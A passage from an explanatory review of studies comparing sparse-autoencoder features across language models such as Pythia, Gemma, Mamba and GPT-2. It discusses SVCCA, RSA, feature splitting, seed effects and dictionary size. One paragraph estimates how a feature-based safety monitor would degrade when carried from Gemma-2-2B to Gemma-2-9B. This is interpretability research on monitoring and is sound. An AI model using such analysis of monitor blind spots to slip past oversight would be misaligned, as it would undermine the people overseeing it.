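Suppose the distances in A are 1 between January and February, 5 between January and whales, and 5.5 between February and whales. In B, the distances between the same pairs are 2, 10 and 11. Both sets of distances rank the pairs in the same order, so the RSA score is 1. Rotating either space doesn't change the score, because rotation preserves distances. Rescaling a space doesn't change it either, because the score depends only on the ranking.

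RSA depends on how the features are paired. If someone lists B's features in the order whales, January, February but keeps A's order, B's distances become 10, 11 and 2, and RSA drops to −0.5 even though neither model has changed. Researchers usually apply such scores to activations, with one row per input, so the rows are already paired. Features come in an arbitrary order, so their rows have to be matched first.

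Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) allows for more differences. It first reduces each table to the directions along which its rows vary most and discards the rest as noise. It then finds the weighted sum of A's remaining columns and the weighted sum of B's that correlate most strongly across the rows. It repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the top correlations.

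Stretching, like rotation, can therefore leave the SVCCA score unchanged. If B's space were A's with one axis stretched tenfold, the weights could undo the stretch, but many of the distances would change, and so would the RSA score. This is one reason two models can have a high SVCCA score and a low RSA score, as most of the pairs that Lan and colleagues compared do. The SVCCA score also doesn't cover the directions discarded at the start.

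The strengths of the features' activations affect both scores only by determining which features are paired. Pairs with well-correlated activations can still be arranged differently in the two models. Lan and colleagues give an example in which the average activation correlation was about 0.6 but SVCCA was only 0.03. Many-to-one pairs can contribute to the low score because they repeat the same row in one table next to different rows in the other. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, discarding these pairs raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

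### Random pairs and missing full stops

The SVCCA and RSA scores expected by chance are hard to work out with a formula, so Lan and colleagues estimated them by pairing the same features at random many times and computing the score each time. The p-value is the share of random pairings that score at least as high as the real one.

Small groups of features score higher by chance. In one comparison of layers from the two Pythia models, random pairings of 228 features for words about time had an average SVCCA of 0.05, while random pairings of 24 features for emotion words averaged 0.15. For these groups, Lan and colleagues ran a second test to check that the high score was specific to the concept, comparing it with scores for randomly chosen sets of features of the same size.

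However, a pairing that got only the broad topic right, for instance by matching months with the wrong months and countries with the wrong countries, would probably beat random pairs easily. A low p-value therefore shows that the pairing carries some information, but not that the paired features are the same.

The score also depends heavily on which pairs of features are kept. Lan and colleagues noticed that features whose strongest activations fall on punctuation, spaces, new lines or padding (filler tokens that make texts the same length) match badly. They suggest that a model may store information about earlier words at a punctuation mark. One model's feature might fire on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because of the name, while another's might fire on the one in "that cat ate!" because of the eating. If the text has few such examples, the two features can look like a match because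 both fire on exclamation marks.

In a test on two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same one-layer model, which had learned to write simple children's stories, many-to-one matching gave an SVCCA of 0.73. Removing the features that fire on full stops and padding raised it to 0.94. Removing the features for seven randomly chosen other tokens left it at 0.73, so the improvement doesn't come simply from having fewer pairs. Pairing the features at random gave 0.004.

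In that experiment the filter removed a modest part of the dictionary. When the search ran in the other direction, filtering raised SVCCA from 0.80 to 0.94 and kept 13,073 of the 16,384 features. The filters remove far more when the models differ. The main experiments exclude a longer list of tokens and also require the two features in a pair to share at least one keyword among the tokens on which they fire most strongly. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 8,170 of 32,768 features remained after the token filters and 4,796 after the removal of shared partners, so the SVCCA score for those two layers describes only about 15% of the dictionary.

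## How similar are the feature spaces of models that differ in size or architecture?

Researchers have applied these methods to models of different sizes, generations and architectures, and the similarity was nearly always far above chance. But most scores cover only a selected part of each dictionary, and the models compared differ in size by a factor of about four at most.

### Pythia and Gemma

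Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared two main pairs of open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, later retitled *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Pythia-70m has six layers and Pythia-160m has twelve. Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B are successive generations of a Google model, about the same size but with 18 and 26 layers respectively. The researchers compared layers of one model in each pair with layers of the other, using published SAEs with 32,768 features per layer for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma.

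The middle layers were the most alike. Layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-70m scored highest against layers 4 to 7 of Pythia-160m, and the last layer of the smaller model was closest to the later layers of the larger one. The Gemma models followed the same pattern. The first layer of each model was no more similar to any layer of the other model than expected by chance. For almost every other pair of layers, at most one random pairing in a hundred scored as high as the real one.

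These results describe a minority of the features. After Lan and colleagues filtered out poor matches and matches that shared a partner, 6% to 23% of the Pythia dictionaries remained, depending on the layers, and 8% to 28% of the Gemma dictionaries. They hypothesized only that the models share some regions of feature space, and they leave open whether the rest differs because the models differ or because SAEs capture features unreliably.

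They then looked at features for particular concepts. GPT-4 wrote lists of keywords for each concept, and the researchers edited them by hand. They put a feature in a concept's group if one of the concept's keywords was among the tokens in the feature's five strongest examples. The table gives the scores for one pair of layers from each pair of models.

| Concept group | Pythia, SVCCA | Pythia, RSA | Gemma, SVCCA |
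|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

When the researchers shuffled the pairs within a group, SVCCA averaged between 0.05 and 0.17. All but one of the real scores were clearly higher. The exception was the countries group in Gemma, where 7% of shuffled pairings scored at least as high as the real one. That group had only 21 features, so a decent score could easily arise by chance.

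The emotions group had the highest score, but its 24 features from each model cover only 13 words. The most common word is "free", with four features in one model and five in the other, and most uses of "free" have nothing to do with emotion. Several features for one word probably point in similar directions in both models, and that alone would raise the score. The researchers have shown that the two models arrange their features for words like "pain", "love" and "free" in a similar way, but this is little evidence that both models represent emotions as Claude 3 Sonnet seems to.

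In the retitled version of their study, Lan and colleagues added comparisons of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, and of Gemma models with versions that Google had trained further to follow instructions. They now make the more modest claim that language models learn "weakly universal features" and that SAEs can't capture them consistently.

One added comparison, between Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-following version, provides a baseline for the others. These are the same model before and after some extra training, so their features should be very similar. At layer 12, SVCCA was 0.84 and about half of the feature pairs survived the filters, but RSA was only 0.25. Models with less in common are unlikely to score much higher across their whole dictionaries.

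Lan and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights in every layer except the one that turns tokens into numbers. These SAEs scored very low against SAEs trained on the real model, and only 1% of pairs survived the filters. This suggests that the similarity between real models comes partly from what they learned. But the control is weaker than it looks, because the researchers trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, against about 8 billion for the published ones, and SAEs of this kind keep only 2% to 4% of pairs even when both models are real.

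### A fourfold difference in size

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used the same method to compare Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, which has about four times as many parameters. They paired features one to one, starting with the most strongly correlated pair.

Layer 14 of the small model and layer 19 of the large one had the highest SVCCA, at 0.73, and neighbouring middle layers scored between 0.64 and 0.71. Early layers scored about 0.35. Layer 39 of the large model, near its end, averaged 0.37. Random pairs scored below 0.04 everywhere, so even the lowest of these scores is well above chance. RSA was also highest in the middle layers, but it never exceeded 0.22 and was below 0.08 at the edges.

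One reason for the gap between the two scores is that stretching the feature space can change RSA but not SVCCA. Suppose four features sit at the corners of a rectangle that is 1 unit wide and 2 tall in model A, and 4 wide and 2 tall in model B. SVCCA is a perfect 1. But the closest features are side by side in A and one above the other in B, so RSA, calculated from all six pairwise distances, is only 0.5.

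A second reason is probably that most pairs of features in a dictionary are unrelated. Feature directions have length one, and two random directions of that length in 2,304 dimensions (the width of Gemma-2-2B) are nearly always between 1.38 and 1.45 apart. Most of the distances therefore fall in this narrow band, and their ranking is close to random. The few informative distances, such as the one between January and February, have little effect on the RSA. If this is right, RSA should be higher for groups of closely related features, and sometimes it is. In the Pythia comparison, Lan and colleagues found an RSA of 0.76 for the names of months. But the calendar group, which is also fairly coherent, scored only 0.09, so this can't be the full explanation.

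An RSA of 0.22 isn't strong evidence against similarity, since even Gemma-1-2B and its own instruction-following version reached only 0.25. But it does rule out the strongest interpretation of the SVCCA result, that the two models organize concepts in the same way.

Son and colleagues found that average activation correlation was highest in early and late layers, where SVCCA is low. The highest correlations were between layer 2 of both models, between layer 6 of both models, and between layer 22 of the small model and layer 39 of the large one, with a peak of 0.74 after filtering.

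The early-layer result is probably due to the many simple, single-token features in those layers, which correlate best regardless of how their directions are arranged. Something similar may happen near the end of the model, where features have to promote particular words, but nobody has checked this.

Someone looking for the counterpart of a small model's feature, such as the one for base64, might miss the best match if they search only the middle layers, where SVCCA is highest.

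### The strange case of "country and people"

To see whether two models treat a mixture of topics alike, Son and colleagues also merged the keywords of two concept groups. Merging "emotions" and "people", for example, would give a list including "happy", "teacher", "sad" and "child".

At layer 10 of both models, "emotion and time" had an SVCCA of 0.62 and "nature and people" had 0.63, against shuffled baselines of 0.13 and 0.17. "Country and people" scored 0.03, below its shuffled baseline of 0.13. The researchers conclude that the models don't represent this combination similarly, perhaps because they are unlikely to group countries and people together during training.

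This explanation is hard to believe, since text about countries surely mentions people at least as often as text about nature does. The comparison also isn't like for like, because the figure for "country and people" comes from layer 10 of the small model and layer 19 of the large one. But Son and colleagues say this combination had a low average score across layers, so the choice of layer probably isn't the only reason for the low score.

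The p-value is odd too. They report 0.02, which should mean that only 2% of random pairings scored 0.03 or more. Since SVCCA can't exceed 1, the average over all random pairings could then be at most

0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.05

But the reported average is 0.13, so the p-value must either be a mistake or count the pairings that scored lower than the real one. If it counts those, the real pairing scored worse than about 98% of random pairings. Two models that arranged these features in unrelated ways should score about as well as random pairs, not much worse. A problem with the pairing or the calculation therefore seems more likely than a real lack of shared structure.

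They also tried phrases made from two groups, such as "happy child". For emotion and time words together, layer 6 of the small model had an SVCCA score of 0.27 with layer 2 of the large model and 0.53 with layer 10. They tested only this combination and call the result preliminary.

### Could tools move unchanged from the small model to the large one?

Son and colleagues conclude from their results that practitioners could build and test interpretability tools on the 2B model "before deploying them unchanged on the 9 B model". If this were true, it would save a lot of work.

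Most tools built for one model can't be used directly on a model of a different width. The residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so a steering vector or classifier built for one has the wrong length for the other. Transferring it would first require a map between the two spaces, and an RSA of 0.22 is a reason to doubt that a simple rotation would be enough.

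A more realistic plan is to use the matched features. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a certain feature fires in the 2B model, the monitor for the 9B model could track that feature's best match. If both features are simply on or off, each fires on 100 tokens in a million, and their correlation is 0.74, the highest average Son and colleagues found, then they fire together on about 74 tokens. The new monitor would miss 26 of the 100 tokens the old one caught and raise 26 alarms the old one didn't. In the middle layers, the average correlation was about 0.60 before filtering, which would mean 40 misses and 40 new alarms.

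Some of these disagreements might be improvements, since the larger model may recognise the concept better, but the only way to find out is to test the monitor on the 9B model. Finding the matched feature also requires an SAE for the 9B model and running that model over a lot of text, which is much of the work that using the small model was supposed to avoid.

Neither study measured whether matched features affect their models' predictions in the same way, which matters when features are used for steering. Lan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

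Son and colleagues call universality a structural property of the Gemma family, "not an accident of size or training noise", but two models, the 2B and the 9B, are too few to show that. Google also trained both to imitate the outputs of a larger model (distillation), which could make them more alike than two models trained independently. It still seems reasonable to develop a procedure on the 2B model, such as a way of finding features that respond to dangerous requests, and then repeat it from the start on the 9B model.

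### A different architecture

Wang and colleagues compared two models of similar size but different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer, while Mamba-130M carries information from earlier tokens forward in a running state instead of using attention. Both models were trained on the same text, the Pile.

The great strength of this study is its controls, which change one more thing at a time.

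| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia's dictionaries | Average best match |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries for a second Pythia, trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random dictionaries, equally sparse | below 0.196 in 99% of cases |

The average best match with Mamba is 0.319 below a perfect 1. Two dictionaries from the same model already fall short by 0.194. Using a model trained from a different seed adds 0.081 to the shortfall, and changing the architecture adds only 0.044 more. These amounts may not add up this way for individual features, but roughly 60% of the average shortfall occurs even without a second model.

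Changing the architecture has a small effect that is hard to measure precisely. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the average matches were 0.81, 0.76 and 0.74, so changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02. The preprint used a different collection of web text for the matching than the later version did, and other details may have changed as well. The average match with Mamba fell by about 0.06 between the two versions, which is more than the whole effect of architecture in either. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia, which probably raised Mamba's average slightly.

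Individual features vary widely around the average match. In the published version, Wang and colleagues found a match above 0.7 in Mamba for over 55% of Pythia's features, and above 0.95 for over a quarter. To measure the effect of architecture, they took each feature's best match in Mamba and subtracted its best match in the second Pythia. The difference was less than 0.05 in either direction for over 60% of features, and between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%. So most features match about as well in Mamba as in another transformer, but a minority match noticeably worse.

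Neurons matched much less closely than features. Their average best match was 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline, and fewer than 15% had a match above 0.4. This comparison calls for caution because Mamba has no exact counterpart of a transformer's MLP neurons, so the researchers used the nearest equivalent.

### What the unmatched features were

A low match could mean that Pythia has a concept that Mamba lacks. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o use each feature's ten strongest examples to rate how complex the feature was and how consistent the examples were. A feature for an opening bracket would get the lowest complexity score, and one for something like feelings of togetherness would get the highest.

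The researchers read a substantial number of the features with a best match below 0.2 and found that they were very likely to be uninterpretable, firing on text with no discernible pattern. They suspect that these features are noise from the training of the SAE or of the model. This fits the random baseline, where one of the dictionaries is random and the average match reaches at most about 0.2.

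This is fairly encouraging for universality, because the researchers didn't find a class of clear, meaningful features that Mamba lacked. However, subtle features could have looked like noise in this check, because GPT-4o saw only each feature's strongest examples. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that rare features outside the dictionaries may behave differently from one model to another.

The features in between are a bigger problem for the claim about large models. They are mostly complex, and matches got worse in deeper layers. A feature for the phrase "more or less" had a match of 0.83 in Mamba, but a Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual works, such as hymns and treatises, matched a Mamba feature for words related to books, videos and events at only 0.355. The last two features are clearly related, but few people would call them the same. Production-scale models are interesting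 largely because of their abstract features, and by this measure abstract features recur less exactly than simple ones even between two small models.

### Do the models also use their features in the same order?

Features in layer 3 of Pythia usually had their best matches around layer 6 of Mamba, and features in layer 6 of Pythia had theirs around layer 12. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so matched features tend to sit at the same relative depth. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may be stretched versions of a common pattern. Lan and colleagues' results for two Pythia models are consistent with this, since the middle of one model resembled the middle of the other.

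Searching in the other direction, from Mamba's features to Pythia's, gave somewhat higher scores. The preprint attributes this to simple features occupying a larger share of Mamba's layers. The first seven layers of Mamba mostly matched the first three of Pythia, one more Mamba layer than exact stretching would predict.

There is also some evidence that Mamba and transformers process information in similar ways. Both can continue a pattern from earlier in the text, predicting B after "A B … A". In a transformer, one attention component marks each token with the token before it, and a later one uses the mark to find B. Wang and colleagues replaced parts of Mamba's internal state with the same parts from a text that had a different token in place of B, and measured how far the score for B fell. Nearly all of the effect came from layer 17, where Mamba stores A and B together and later retrieves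 them. The main difference is that Mamba stores the pair one token late, on the token *after* B. The researchers compared only this one mechanism, and did so by hand, but their experiment provides causal evidence, which correlations between features can't.

A repeat of the feature comparison with RWKV-169M, another model that isn't a standard transformer, found nearly the same pattern with slightly lower scores. The published version of the paper adds a comparison between the 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba. These models are much larger, but again about the same size as each other, so the comparison doesn't test whether a small model's features recur in a bigger one.

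### How wide are the gaps?

Few of the comparisons involve models that differ much in size. The size ratio is the larger model's nominal parameter count divided by the smaller model's.

| Models | Size ratio | What they share | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-layer models | 1 | Design, training text, tokenizer | Median best match | 0.72 |
| Pythia-160M and a second copy | 1 | Design, training text, tokenizer | Average best match | 0.725 |
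| Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | 1.2 | Training text, tokenizer | Average best match | 0.681 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-following version | 1 | Nearly everything | SVCCA; RSA | 0.84; 0.25 |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | about 1 | Tokenizer | SVCCA, concept groups | 0.30–0.66 |
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 2.3 | Training text, tokenizer | SVCCA, concept groups | 0.50–0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 | Tokenizer, distillation from a larger model | SVCCA; RSA, best layers | 0.73; 0.22 |

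The scores in different rows mostly aren't comparable. For example, a best match of 0.72 is a correlation between two features' strengths, while an SVCCA of 0.73 measures how well thousands of directions line up.

The step from the one-layer model to a production-scale one is much larger than any of these. Pythia-70m, the smallest of the other models in the table, has 24 times as many MLP neurons as the one-layer model. Pythia-6.9B has over 1,000 times as many, and it is small by commercial standards. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. A factor of 1,000 is five fourfold increases, and the studies in the table cover about one of them, in a different part of the range.

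The share of features that would survive five steps up in size depends on whether the same ones survive each time. Suppose 80% of a model's features have a good match in a model four times its size. If each step lost a random fifth of the remaining features, about 33% (0.8⁵) would survive all five. If the same 80% survived every time, because they were simple features that any language model needs, the share would stay at 80%. Wang and colleagues' results suggest something closer to the second case for features that fire on single tokens, and closer to the first for abstract ones. None of the three studies singles out base64, DNA sequences or a particular script, so it's hard to say where those features would fall.

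### Do models become more alike as they grow?

One argument for optimism is that larger models may be more similar to one another than small ones are. If so, the losses at each step would shrink as models grew. The best-known version of this idea, the platonic representation hypothesis, holds that models converge towards similar representations as they get larger and better trained. Lan and colleagues cite it but say they neither claim that models converge nor test whether they do.

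If larger models had more similar feature spaces, the two Gemma models should be more similar to each other than the two Pythia models, which are over ten times smaller. But in the paper's table of concept groups, the Gemma pair scored lower in five of the six, with an average SVCCA of 0.49 against 0.63 for Pythia. This is weak evidence against convergence, because the comparison puts Gemma at a disadvantage. The Pythia models share a design and training text, while the Gemma models come from different generations. The figures also come from only one pair of layers per comparison, and the Gemma dictionaries are half the size of the Pythia ones.

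The high SVCCA between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B also leaves open whether feature spaces converge as models grow, since it doesn't show that these two models are more similar than smaller ones would be. Testing for convergence requires several pairs of models that differ only in size. The Pythia family would suit this test because its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and share the same tokenizer and very similar training text. Someone could train the same kind of dictionary on each model and use the same million tokens to match the smallest model's features against those of every larger one. This would show which features drop out at each step, and whether models of neighbouring sizes become more alike towards the top of the range.

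## How much does the answer depend on how the dictionary was trained?

A researcher training an SAE chooses its type, number of features, random seed, and the content and amount of its training text. Each choice changes which features the SAE learns, even when the language model stays the same. So when a small model's feature seems to be missing from a large model, the reason may be how the dictionary was trained.

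### How one base64 feature becomes three

Model A's smallest dictionary, with 512 features, has a single base64 feature. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three. One fires mainly on letters in base64 strings, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ASCII text (basic English letters, digits and punctuation). The 16,384-feature dictionary has many, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

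ASCII text leaves a pattern in base64 that could explain the ASCII feature, even though a person can't tell at a glance what a base64 string encodes. ASCII uses only seven of the eight bits in each byte, and the first bit is always zero. As a result, the first of every four base64 characters must be a capital letter or one of a to f, as in ICAgICAg, which encodes six spaces. A model that uses this pattern can predict the next characters slightly better.

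Splitting lowers match scores, as in the earlier example of a DNA feature split eleven ways. If an on/off base64 feature that fires on 90 tokens splits into three parts that each fire on 30 of them, each part has a correlation of about √(30/90) = 0.58 with the original. Several studies count a match only above 0.7, so all three parts would fail and base64 would be counted as missing from the larger dictionary, even though the parts together cover all 90 tokens.

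When a feature splits, a part that covers a share s of the original's tokens has a correlation of about √s with the original, so it must cover at least 49% of those tokens to pass the 0.7 cut-off. A split into 60, 20 and 10 tokens would pass, because the largest part would have a correlation of √(60/90) = 0.82. Whether the base64 feature counts as recurring can therefore depend on how evenly it split.

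Splitting also helps explain why the base64 feature in model A had a correlation of only 0.38 with the formula for base64, but 0.85 with its match in model B. The formula is meant to cover all of base64, while the feature is one of three that divide it between them. B's dictionary is the same size as A's and seems to have divided base64 in much the same way. Sonnet's smallest dictionary is about 250 times larger, so there is no reason to expect it to divide base64 the same way.

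### Larger dictionaries also add and combine features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger dictionary only splits the same features into finer ones. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it can be broken down further). They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

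SAE stitching adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. In GPT-2, features whose cosine similarity to the closest feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so the researchers used that threshold to sort the rest.

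They then turned small dictionaries into larger ones in stages, from 768 features to 12,288. At each stage they added the new features, then replaced groups of old features with similar ones from the larger dictionary. On average, both steps reduced the error. Adding features made more of them fire on each token, while replacing them made fewer fire, because narrower features describe the same activation with fewer parts.

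The small dictionaries were therefore missing things that GPT-2 represents. If two dictionaries of the same model can differ like this, then when a feature appears in Sonnet's dictionaries but not in the one-layer model's, the one-layer model may have learned it too.

Some features in the larger dictionaries were close to several features in the smaller one, which isn't what splitting would produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so two of them fire for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so only one fires for a blue square.

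The sparsity penalty favors one combined feature over two more basic ones. Suppose that blue and square each contribute one unit to the activation, at right angles to each other. Separate features have strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

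Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It describes each direction as a sum of a few simpler ones. The direction of an "Einstein" feature, for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled features in smaller dictionaries.

This complicates matching features one at a time. A small model might have a general feature for scientists, while a larger dictionary has features for Einstein and many other individual scientists. A search for the best match could then find no good counterpart in the larger model, even though that model represents the fact that someone is a scientist well. Leask and colleagues doubt that simply enlarging the dictionary will ever give a canonical set of features, and suggest trying several sizes and choosing the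 one that suits the task.

### Can a broad feature come back?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is more optimistic. It assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, called atoms, with only a few active at a time. On this assumption, plus some conditions on the training data, the authors prove that an SAE of almost any size recovers the most common atoms, as long as it allows the right number of active features. With m features in the dictionary, atom i is certain to be recovered if

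pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. Enlarging the dictionary shrinks T(m), so more atoms pass the test and those that already passed stay in.

The guarantee is weak. If the share for the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as √m, where m is the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

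They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of the feature directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching features by activation correlation instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. So most features in a fairly small dictionary also appear in dictionaries up to 32 times larger, and common features are more likely to reappear than rare ones.

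The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad feature and the narrow ones. The authors found examples among features for the first letters of a text:

| Dictionary size | Share of inputs on which the broad "a" feature fires: ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
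| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the broad feature. In the largest, the broad feature returned alongside the narrow ones. Letting the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per input as the largest ones prevented the loss of the broad feature. This suggests that splitting comes partly from too strict a limit on the number of active features.

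If base64 behaves the same way, a large enough dictionary should have one feature for all base64 as well as several for its parts, and the broad feature would easily match the one-layer model's base64 feature. But the paper tests only embedding models and leaves the residual stream for later work. It also predicts that the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's Sonnet dictionaries is too high, in which case a base64 feature that split in Sonnet may not have reappeared.

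### A different seed gives different features

Even when the dictionary size is fixed, retraining from another random seed gives different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two EleutherAI researchers trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs in the main pair had 32,768 features each and were trained on the output of one MLP layer of Pythia-160M over 8 billion tokens.

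A feature counted as shared only if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same partner by feature direction and by encoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features, and a pair of 131,072-feature SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. EleutherAI reports about 53% in a blog post on a similar experiment.

The cosine similarities fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common, so most of the unshared features didn't come close to matching.

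The share of features without a counterpart in another dictionary fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so some features may have no counterpart however many dictionaries one trains.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't show that a feature would appear in another dictionary. One unmatched feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given its description scored 0.865 at identifying the passages that activated it, where guessing would score 0.5. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on single characters or short fragments inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

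The share of matched features fell as the dictionary grew or as more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a sparsity penalty (used for the one-layer model and Sonnet) were more consistent than TopK SAEs (used for GPT-4).

### What this does to comparisons between models

If dictionaries trained from different seeds share 42% of their features, a comparison of two models with exactly the same features would also find about 42% shared. A reader who didn't know about the effect of the seed might conclude that most features belong to one model only. A result of 30% would be fairly judged against that 42%, as 30/42, or about 71% of what identical models would score.

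To interpret a score between dictionaries from different models, we need a baseline score between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Wang and colleagues measured an average best match of 0.806 for this baseline, compared with 0.681 between Pythia and Mamba. Few of the other comparisons have such a baseline.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also compares its two embedding models, but without a baseline. Their largest dictionaries have 131,072 features each. About 11,000 (8%) matched across the models with an activation correlation above 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) matched above 0.5. The matched features included ones for mechanical bearings, comments in source code and trade tariffs. In the EleutherAI study, two dictionaries of this size trained on the same model, Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features by a test of directions and encoder weights. Much of the mismatch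 between the embedding models could therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

Seed differences can make two models look less alike, but they can't produce a strong match between unrelated features. The correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 for base64, DNA, Arabic and Hebrew in the one-layer models therefore reflect real matches. A poor match is ambiguous, because it could come from a seed difference or from an actual difference between the models.

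Two SAEs initialised from the same seed start from the same random directions and may keep traces of them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told the EleutherAI researchers that it had used one seed for every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection. The researchers think this probably helped another group match features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. The shared seed is less of a worry for comparisons of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, because their feature directions have different numbers of dimensions and Son and colleagues matched the features by activation.

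### Which features come back every time

The EleutherAI study mostly measures how much two dictionaries overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues instead measured how reliably each individual feature returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, all on the same text. They took one SAE as the reference and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7:

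reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the 95 other dictionaries, but 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of them and 10% appeared in at most 5%. If every feature had the same 75% chance of returning, nearly all would appear in about 71 dictionaries, give or take 10, and almost none would appear in more than 90. Whether a feature returns therefore depends mostly on the feature rather than on chance.

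The features that rarely returned fired less often than the stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tended to respond to the surface form of text, such as word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. In descriptions written by a language model, "substring" appeared for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5 predicted with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable from its description alone.

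The stable features also mattered more to the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they fire.

However, the unstable features have some structure. Together, their directions occupy a smaller region of activation space than those of the stable features, and this region is roughly the same in every dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE describes the region with a different set of directions. Similarly, the grid on a flat map can be turned to any angle and still locate every point.

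To check that this could happen, they built an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 nearly every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but they don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in real models.

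If the explanation is right, two language models could hold the same information in such a region even if few of their features matched one to one. A researcher would have to compare groups of features to see the resemblance.

The type of SAE also mattered a great deal:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
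| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The SAE with a sparsity penalty was the most consistent and the least accurate. Comparing models using only the most reproducible type of SAE may therefore miss part of what the models represent. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAE, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

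The trade-off may be avoidable. The same researchers pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE, and its features were much more stable.

### How much text, and which text

Training text affects the features in two ways, through its amount and its subject matter. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the EleutherAI matching rule. For the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the share of features matching the reference was:

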